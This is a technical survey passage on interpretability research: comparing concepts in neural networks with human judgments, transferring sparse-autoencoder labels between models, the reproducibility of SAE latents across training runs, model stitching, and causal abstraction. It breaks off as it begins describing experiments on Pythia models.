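Later studies have applied the method to language models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who derived 66 dimensions each from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision and found strong alignment between the models and people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 judgments from each of 77 open-weight models to find out which design choices make them more human-like. Results also vary with the type of item. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), multimodal models agreed with people on 58.5 to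 63.5 per cent of comparisons between images, 51.5 to 56.1 per cent of those between images and text, and a smaller share of those between texts.

People are an imperfect standard for matching network features to concepts. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that people agree with one another on only 67 per cent of odd-one-out choices, which limits how well any model can score. Some human dimensions are also hard to name. The 66 in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "wood-related or brown" and "repetitive or spiky".

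Automatic labelling doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), people classified 1,059 dimensions as mainly semantic or mainly visual. Three language models described the same dimensions, and two others classified them from the descriptions. The resulting labels agreed with the human majority for only 52 per cent of dimensions.

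### Carrying labels from one model to another

Once researchers have labelled one model's features, they can try to transfer the labels to another model. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) start from a labelled SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, which they call a Concept Atlas. They run the same 500,000 texts through Gemma and a new model. For each text, they record the highest activation of every atlas latent and every neuron in the new model. Because they keep only one value per latent or neuron for each text, the two models can use different tokenizers.

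Let A_c and A_s hold these values for the atlas and the new model, with one row per text, scaled to length 1. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the matrix T that minimises

‖A_s − A_cT⊤‖², with TT⊤ = I.

Each row of T describes one of the new model's neurons in terms of atlas latents. To find neurons related to chess, a researcher builds a query with a 1 for each chess latent and a 0 for the others, then ranks the neurons by the cosine between their rows and the query. The researcher can also use the list of cosines as a direction for steering the new model towards chess.

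To check the map, Puri and colleagues ranked texts by how strongly they activated an atlas latent, and again by how strongly they activated the translated direction in the new model. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86 for the models and layers they reported. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.046 for a random ranking.

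A retrieval test went much better. The researchers took 454 neurons in one layer of a Llama model, generated texts that fitted each neuron's existing description, and used the atlas to search for the neuron. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right neuron always comes first, was 0.97. Unrestricted linear regression scored 0.03, hardly better than chance at 0.015. Steering several Llama layers at once achieved 85 per cent of the possible increase in concept-related outputs, compared with 2 per cent for random directions.

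The retrieval result applies to neurons with reliable descriptions, because the researchers had filtered out the rest. An ordinary query has no such filter, and some neuron always ranks first, even if the new model has no neuron for the concept. A label can also fit loosely. In one of the paper's examples, a search for an atlas latent labelled as dream-related found a neuron in a Llama model that responded to a passenger waking as a plane landed. The neuron may represent sleep or waking up, and the atlas label alone isn't enough to tell which. Language models also wrote the atlas's labels, so any mistakes in them carry over.

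In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) compare vision models without transferring labels. They cut images from one class into patches and approximate each model's activations as A ≈ UW, where W contains ten concept directions and U gives the strength of each concept in each patch. They then use sparse linear regression to predict one model's U from the other model's activations. A concept counts as shared if its predicted and true strengths correlate.

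They tested the method on a difference they had created. They trained one network on bird photographs in which a pink square appeared on 70 per cent of the pictures of common eiders, and another on photographs in which it appeared at random on half the pictures of every species. The square could help the first network recognise eiders but gave the second no information about species. When they used the second network's activations to predict the first's pink-square concept, the correlation was about zero, while the similarity of other concepts stayed high.

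In real models, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's true strengths with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the network. For concepts that mattered to the classification, worse predictions changed the outputs more, so at least some of the differences affected classification.

They also warn that two dissimilar concepts can have the same top pictures, so they show the pictures where the prediction errs most in either direction. For a ResNet-50 concept that responded to hands lifting barbells, the prediction from a small vision transformer was too high for weight plates and too low for people around gym equipment. They suggest that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights, but the result shows only that a sparse linear combination of activations in one layer could not reproduce the concept.

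### Concepts without a word

All these methods rely on human descriptions at some point, but a network may have concepts that no existing word describes. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for them. Their best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that human players did not have, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title.

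Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word makes a concept easier to discuss and to combine with others. It also discourages people from assuming the concept is a familiar one. If researchers call a neuron's concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, they are more likely to remember that it may differ from human sentiment.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to teach a language model new words. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. In one example, the training prompts asked for "a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new word, and were paired with short answers. They then asked the model for a description or synonym of the word. To check the reply, they replaced the word in the prompt with it and measured whether it had the same effect.

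They trained words for seven concepts in Gemma-3-4B. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples each kind of prompt closed:

| Concept | New word | Model's long description | First synonym offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% ("unmatched") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% ("solitary") |
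| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% ("small") |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Some synonyms worked even though, to people, they seemed unrelated to the original word. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal experiment, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Some people might take "a lack answer" to mean one that lacks detail, so this synonym may not be strictly machine-only.

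The 127 per cent score for wrong answers shows that an inaccurate description can score well. The description instructed the model to answer with random words or strings of characters, misspell words and refuse to engage. Such answers are certainly wrong, but they are not much like ordinary false answers. The score measured only wrongness, so it did not reflect this difference.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) found that new words made a model follow a concept more closely than a common low-cost form of fine-tuning did. But the study did not optimize the fine-tuning settings, and its fine-tuned model often repeated itself.

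Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim anticipated several objections. One is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They reply that superhuman systems are more likely to widen the gap. Another is that existing words are enough, since a longer description can express any concept. They accept that this may be possible but consider it too cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. The later experiment gives the second objection some support, because long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average. But people could already name most of the concepts in the experiment, so it was not a strong test.

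The concept closest to a machine's own was "likely", which describes an answer that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. When the prompt used a new word for this concept, the weaker model produced likely answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. People could then use the word to ask for likely answers without knowing what those answers had in common.

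Reading the meaning off the trained embedding is unreliable. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reviews work on trained prompts, which also consist of learned embeddings, and reports that the real words nearest to them are often misleading and sometimes contradict the task. Training examples don't fix the meaning either, since a new word trained on the photographs of dogs in parks could mean any of the three labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, says there is still too little research into concepts that matter to a model but fit no human category.

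## Whether a match survives retraining

A label for a latent, or a match with a latent in another model, usually comes from a single SAE training run. To find out how much depends on that run, researchers can train the SAE again on the same layer, with the same data and settings but a different seed, and check which latents reappear. The network hasn't changed, so any difference between the two SAEs comes from their training.

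Suppose a latent from one network matches a latent from another, but nothing like it appears when researchers retrain the first SAE. If they had used only the second run, they would have found no match, even though neither network had changed. Retraining also gives a baseline for comparing two networks. If only 42 per cent of latents match between two SAEs trained on the same network, a match rate of 40 per cent between two networks is little evidence that their features differ.

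### How many latents return

The 42 per cent figure comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both. Ghosh and colleagues later borrowed this strict test. For larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30 per cent of latents were shared.

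Further runs found more of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model predicted its activity well from that description. The latent it was matched with in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A convincing label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same latent.

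The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each input. This may explain why *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) found that 94 per cent of latents had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7 when comparing L1-trained SAEs of equal size on GPT-2.

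Leask and colleagues focused on changes in SAE size and asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. When they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so it had missed some information. Larger SAEs also combined concepts in single latents. A second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of a large one, broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. The cosine that best separated new latents from familiar ones was 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so a matching threshold chosen for one model may not work for another.

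Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. In their theory, a small SAE learns the most common features, and larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every one of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 latents. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and came back in larger ones, as the theory predicts. But about 30 per cent of the latents lacked a match in at least one larger SAE, so a researcher with a single SAE can't assume that a given latent would have a match at every size.

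### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, called on researchers to report consistency across runs routinely, along with reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure matches two dictionaries of m latents one to one and averages the cosines between decoder directions, ignoring sign:

PW-MCC = (1/m) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))|,

where π is the matching that makes the total largest. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This doesn't contradict the finding of 42 per cent, because an average gives partial credit to weak matches. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

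Latents that were active more often were much more consistent. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs with similar directions also had similar explanations. A language model rated the similarity of the explanations at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with cosines above 0.58, and at 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

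Song and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why TopK SAEs could be consistent. Two SAEs must have identical dictionaries, up to order and scale, if no two combinations of k latents produce the same activation vector, both SAEs reconstruct the data exactly, and the data include enough different combinations. The theorem assumes a number of examples equal to k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16 latents with 3 active, that is about 940,000. For a dictionary of realistic size, it is far more than any training run could supply, and real SAEs never reconstruct exactly. The theorem therefore shows that consistency is possible but does not guarantee it.

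Some researchers object that an SAE is only a useful way to break activations down, so its latents needn't be the same each time it is trained. Song and colleagues reply that a useful breakdown is more valuable if others can reproduce it, and that explanations of larger mechanisms are hard to check when their parts change from run to run.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

An overall score doesn't show which latents are unreliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2, picked one as the anchor, and computed each of its latents' reappearance rate:

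p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7].

The sum runs over the other N = 95 SAEs, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of latent j in SAE k, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent with a counterpart in 57 of the 95 therefore has a rate of 0.6.

The mean rate was about 0.75, but few latents had rates near it. Many returned in almost every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. The researchers called a latent stable if its rate was at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (4 or fewer).

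They then tested how much each group matters by setting a random sample of its latents to zero. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They measured how much of the variance in GPT-2's activations the SAE still explained, and how much GPT-2's predictions worsened when the SAE's reconstruction replaced those activations. Removing stable latents still did much more damage on both measures. Because the samples were random, the result doesn't rule out a few unstable latents with large effects.

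Unstable latents often responded to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones.

Retraining also revealed a problem that automatic explanations did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, explanations of the latents could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia, but a much smaller share of the latents was stable across retraining.

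### How a plane can return without its axes

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but as a group they occupied a similar region of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions along which one SAE's unstable latents varied, and these directions also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs.

For example, a network's activations might be spread evenly over a clock face. One SAE learns three latents, which point from the centre to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Another learns three that point to 2, 6 and 10. Each SAE can rebuild any point on the face from one or two of its latents. A point at 12 needs one latent in the first SAE and two in the second, which adds its latents for 10 and 2. For a point at 2 it's the other way round, so neither dictionary is better overall.

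Every latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so none has a match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same plane. If the network also had a feature perpendicular to that plane, both SAEs could recover it.

The researchers tested this mechanism on artificial data. They planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with the last 20 all in one plane, and made each input by adding eight of the features together. Latents for the first 80 features reappeared in almost every run and pointed almost exactly in the planted directions. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

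In GPT-2 the shared region is much bigger than a plane. The unstable latents filled the equivalent of 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain 65 per cent of the squared length of an average direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their directions gives better evidence of a shared subspace, because it worked almost as well on other SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that a shared subspace may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

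An unstable latent may be a poor unit for matching even when it reflects something the network represents. Comparing the planes that groups of latents span could reveal agreement that comparing single latents would miss.

### More data, same ambiguity

More training data reduces the share of unstable latents, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share levelled off at about 8 per cent when the SAEs had been trained on 10 billion tokens.

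Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction improved much sooner than the latents stabilised. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the 500-million-token reference. But only 47.3 per cent of latents passed the strict test even with 50 million tokens and the more reproducible of two designs.

They also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data should converge on the same latents if the SAEs have the same objective, the data represents that objective accurately, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of its latents. The clock face violates the last condition because its two dictionaries are equally good, so no amount of data would favor one over the other.

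Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, two independent runs might agree less than this comparison suggests.

A shared starting point has affected other results too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed, which probably made it easier for an earlier study to match these SAEs' latents across layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from training data, to shared initialisation.

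### Predicting stability from one run

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability within a single SAE, because training many takes a lot of compute. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three sparsity levels. They called a latent stable if it had a counterpart in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither. The share of stable latents was 64 per cent with 64 latents active at once, 56 per cent with 128, and 3.4 per cent with 256. The last figure is so low partly because most latents in that dictionary were never active.

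This is a looser standard than Gerasimov and colleagues used. If runs are independent, a latent that reappears in 80 per cent of runs has a 64 per cent chance of appearing in both of two further runs and so counting as stable.

The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent was active. Combining six such statistics raised the AUROC to 0.869. Crowded latents tended to be the stable ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more ways to place the latents.

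Crowded latents might match the wrong counterpart. On the clock face, an SAE with four evenly spaced latents would have one within 45 degrees of any direction. The cosine would be at least 0.707, so every latent in the plane would pass the threshold, whatever it represented. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing activations. Stable latents and their best matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03, so the matches seem to be real. The check covers only latents that returned, so it doesn't explain why the others didn't.

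Fitting the predictor requires first training several SAEs to learn which latents are stable. A version fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 its AUROC was 0.772, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model. All the runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made their latents easier to match.

### What stability costs

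The simplest remedy is to change the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. In this comparison, the more stable the design, the less variance it explained. Training the encoder and decoder independently gives an SAE extra freedom to settle on different latents, so *Aligned Training* changes how the two relate. This change made TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B more consistent throughout training.

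Another remedy is to pool latents from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They initialized a new SAE with these latents and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its automatic explanations scored slightly higher (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information.

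The main drawback of pooling is having to train all the original SAEs, although a modest number was enough. Pooling also discards latents that few runs find, including any that represent something rare but important. The brief final training made some of the chosen latents less reproducible again, and the researchers take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

Reporting stability requires at least one more training run, but no change to the SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting it as standard practice, and presenting an SAE's latents as one valid approximate breakdown, not as the model's true features.

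### Stable errors and unstable features

Planted features show that a latent can be correct without being stable. The researchers had used the 20 features in the plane to make the data, so the features were real, but their latents rarely reappeared after retraining. Song and colleagues found a milder case when they gave SAEs 160 latents to recover 80 planted features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the planted directions, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. The first score covers only the 80 best latents, while the second also includes the spare ones, which can differ between runs.

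Such scores also need a null baseline. In another of their tests, with 16 planted features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard SAEs 0.63. But among 16 random directions in eight dimensions, the one closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.68 with it, so the standard SAEs may have done no better than chance.

Stability also doesn't show that a latent is right. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives the same directions every time on the same data. If French words and digits tended to appear in the same sentences, its first direction would mix the two counts on every run. SAEs can make repeatable mistakes too, such as absorption, which the penalty on total activation encourages whatever the seed.

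Large synthetic tests suggest that such errors are common. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, many of them in hierarchies like animal, dog and golden retriever. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than there are features. The best design detected features with an F1 of about 0.88, while probes given the correct labels reached 0.97. The design with the best reconstruction recovered the features poorly. For most designs, scores barely differed across five seeds, but the runs may still have made different mistakes, since different latents can produce the same average score.

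Giving an SAE the correct settings doesn't solve the problem either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the designs that missed nearly all of 3,200 planted directions had the right dictionary size and the right number of active latents. Features could be easier or harder to recover in real networks than in these tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how they are correlated, and that some may not be single directions.

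A latent that reappears in every retraining run and points in the right direction may still represent something that the network computes but never uses. Retraining the SAE can't reveal this, because the SAE is trained only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output, as well as how many point in the same direction.

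## Testing a match by intervention, and how flexible maps can pass the test

If two parts have the same function, removing either one should change the output in the same way, and replacing one with the other should leave the output unchanged. Researchers test this by altering a network's activations and running the remaining layers. The test is fairly simple within one network, but between two networks it requires a map from one representation space to the other, and a flexible enough map can make unrelated parts pass.

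### Removing a latent and its match

In November 2026, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* reported a removal test for SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of an image network. Removing a latent means subtracting its contribution (its activation times its decoder direction) at every position in the image. The later layers then process what remains, and the output changes by some amount δ. Removing the latent's match from the second SAE gives another change, δ′. The pair passes if

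Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

where the sums run over 500 test images. A match just passes if removing it has the right effect at half the size. The causal similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues defined would give such a pair a perfect score, because it ignores size.

The study trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and used decoder directions to match them one to one with latents in each of the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. A match counted as strong if its decoder and encoder cosines were both above 0.7.

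| Layer | Latents per SAE | Strong matches | Pairs that passed | Share of all pairs | Share of strong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% | 89% |

No weak match passed. None of the 3,200 control pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when the study shuffled partners among trained latents. The differences in pass rate between settings may have more to do with the SAEs than with the layers. The SAEs for DINOv2's layer 6 used 552 latents at a time on average, compared with 76 for the SAEs with the highest pass rate.

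High decoder similarity alone is weak evidence that two latents match. The study copied each SAE, kept the decoder directions and shuffled the encoder directions among the latents. Each latent then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the test, because the matched latents were active in different places.

The disagreement between two latents can also be calculated at the layer itself, before the later layers run. It equals

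1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the latents' co-activation, and r is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. If c and ρ are both 0.9 and r is 1, the disagreement is 0.38. The pair exceeds the limit of 0.25 even though it scores well on both of the usual measures.

This calculation takes about a hundredth of a second per pair, and it predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The full test is still useful because later layers can magnify a small disagreement. For one pair, the disagreement was 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, and new images gave a similar result.

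Some latents might match poorly only because the second SAE splits each of them into several. To check, the study fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to each latent's contribution. This fixed at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weak matches in any setting, so clean splits explain few of the failures.

### Stitching two networks together

Both SAEs in that study read the same layer, so the same later layers could process either removal. Two different networks have no layers in common. Model stitching tests whether one network can use the other's representation. It joins the first i layers of a front network, f, to the layers after layer j of an end network, g, through a map T:

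h(x) = g₍after j₎(T(f₍up to i₎(x))).

Researchers freeze both networks and train only T, which is usually affine (a linear map plus a constant). If the stitched network performs about as well as the end network alone, they conclude the two representations are functionally similar. By this standard, networks trained on the same task from different seeds usually match well.

T is usually trained to minimise the stitched network's task error. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, show that this can be very misleading. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared the layers within each network. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Stitching did so for only 64 per cent of layers in the ResNet-18s and 24 per cent in the transformers, while CKA and several other measures did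 so every time.

Stitching also did poorly at finding corresponding layers in ResNet-18 networks with different seeds. It identified the right layer 35 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for linear CKA. On the vision transformer, no measure was right more than 35 per cent of the time.

Direct matching ignores the task and chooses T to make the translated activations as close as possible to the end network's own. It passed the first test perfectly. Balogh and Jelasity started training on the task from the direct-matching solution, so the training must have caused the failures. They argue that T learns to produce activations that are unlike any the end network normally has but happen to lead to the right answer.

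Stitching can also mislead when the activations look normal. Suppose one network recognises cats by their shape, and another by a red pixel added to every cat picture. On pictures with both cues, an affine map can turn the second network's "red pixel" direction into the first network's "cat shape" direction, and the stitched network will identify every cat. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) describes work by Smith and colleagues (2025), who found that networks trained to use different cues could be stitched together in this way. Smith's team also found that T could use a cue that neither network had been trained on, if it helped to predict the labels.

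Athanasiadis and colleagues reproduced the first problem by joining a front network that had learned to classify pictures by the colour of an added pixel to an end network that had learned from ordinary pictures. Without the pixel, the front network did little better than chance. They trained T in four ways: to produce the correct labels, or to reproduce the end network's outputs, its activations at the join, or its activations at the join and in the layers that follow. All four made the deep layers of the two networks look highly similar.

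The researchers exposed the difference by changing the training inputs. For each picture, they adjusted random noise until the front network represented the noise almost exactly as it represented the picture. They then trained T on these synthetic inputs. In the cat example, the front network represents noise with a red pixel as it would a cat, but the end network does not, so training on the end network's response no longer makes T turn red pixels into cats. Measured similarity soon fell to chance level. It stayed high only when T learned from the labels, which do not depend on the end network's response.

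The same change revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors). Earlier stitching studies had found these two kinds of network similar. The change also lowered the similarity between networks that differed only in their seeds, though less sharply. Neither network would receive these synthetic inputs in normal use, so some of the lost similarity may not matter for real pictures. Athanasiadis and colleagues found no training objective that was best for every architecture, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for judging the objectives.

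### Exchanging one quantity at a time

Stitching transfers the whole representation in one direction, so it can succeed by relying on information that the front network carries but never uses. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduces a method that can exchange a single quantity between networks in both directions.

We can apply this test to networks A and C, which count French words and digits. Suppose C is processing a sentence with 2 French words and 3 digits. Its activations are (−1.2, 3.4) and its output is 7. A has read a different sentence, with 10 French words. If A's French neuron corresponds to C's French direction, we can replace C's French count with A's 10 without changing C's digit count. C's activations become (3.6, 9.8) and its output becomes 23, which is correct for 10 French words and 3 digits.

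Grant's method learns a rotation Qᵢ for each network i, along with an overall scale, which places different quantities on separate coordinates. A matrix D of zeros and ones selects the coordinates to exchange. To transfer a quantity from network k to network i, the method computes

h_new = Qᵢ⁻¹[(1 − D)Qᵢhᵢ + DQₖhₖ]

and runs the rest of network i. It trains the rotations so that the network then behaves as it should if only that quantity had changed. The same rotations also have to work for exchanges within each network. Comparing ten networks takes ten rotations, while stitching every pair in both directions would take 90 maps.

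Grant applied the method to small networks trained on counting tasks, such as reading a series of symbols and producing the same number of responses. Recurrent networks encoded numbers differently depending on the task. The method also revealed differences between toxic and non-toxic versions of a small DeepSeek model.

To exchange one quantity, a researcher has to specify the quantity and how the output should change. That specification amounts to a simple algorithm for the task, and researchers can also compare a single network directly with such an algorithm.

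### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers call this second kind of comparison causal abstraction. Suppose the task is to decide whether the first and second pairs in a list of four items have the same relation, either "same" or "different". One algorithm finds the relation within each pair and then checks whether the two relations agree. For A A B C, the relations are "same" and "different", so the output is "no".

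If a network works this way, some part of it should hold the answer for the first pair. To test a candidate part, researchers run the network on A A B C but give that part the value it takes on D E F F, where the first pair is different. The algorithm would now have two answers of "different", so its output would change to "yes", and the network's should too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

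The part can be something other than a neuron. Distributed alignment search, a standard method, trains an invertible map φ on a layer's activations h. It swaps some coordinates of φ(h), then applies φ⁻¹ to return to the network's original activation space. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report that no set of neurons in a network trained on this task seemed to correspond to the algorithm's variables, but a rotation was enough to reveal them.

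The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, under fairly mild conditions, a network that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for that task by choosing a suitable φ for each algorithm. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

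### A map that looks up the answers

The theorem has five conditions:

- **Countable inputs:** the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
- **Injectivity:** different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- **Surjectivity:** for every layer and every possible answer, some activation vector would make the network give that answer.
- **Size:** the network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
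- **Success:** the network solves the task.

A single layer is enough to show the main idea of the proof. φ maps each input to a vector in which every coordinate alone identifies the input. There are enough real numbers to do this because the set of inputs is countable. The coordinate chosen for "Are the first two items the same?" therefore determines the answer, but like every other coordinate, it also determines everything else about the input.

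Second, an exchange combines coordinates from different inputs. Suppose A A B C is number 17 in the list and D E F F is number 42. After the exchange, the chosen coordinate identifies input 42 and the others identify input 17. No single input produces this combination, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The combination shows which exchange took place, so we can work out that the algorithm would answer "yes". We then have φ⁻¹ send it to any unused activation vector that leads the network to answer "yes". Surjectivity ensures that such vectors exist, and since the possible exchanges can also be listed, we never run out of unused ones.

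Doing this for every exchange gives an accuracy of 100 per cent. For algorithms with more steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer. φ acts as a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answer to every exchange, and the network only has to output that answer. Such maps could also align two unrelated networks with the same algorithm, making their parts seem to match.

The conditions are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights are almost certain to be injective if we ignore rounding. Surjectivity can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but this seems rare in practice. The theorem doesn't show that training could find φ from a limited number of examples, so the researchers tested that separately.

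### Perfect scores on untrained models

The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records which name is repeated. They used an invertible neural network as φ.

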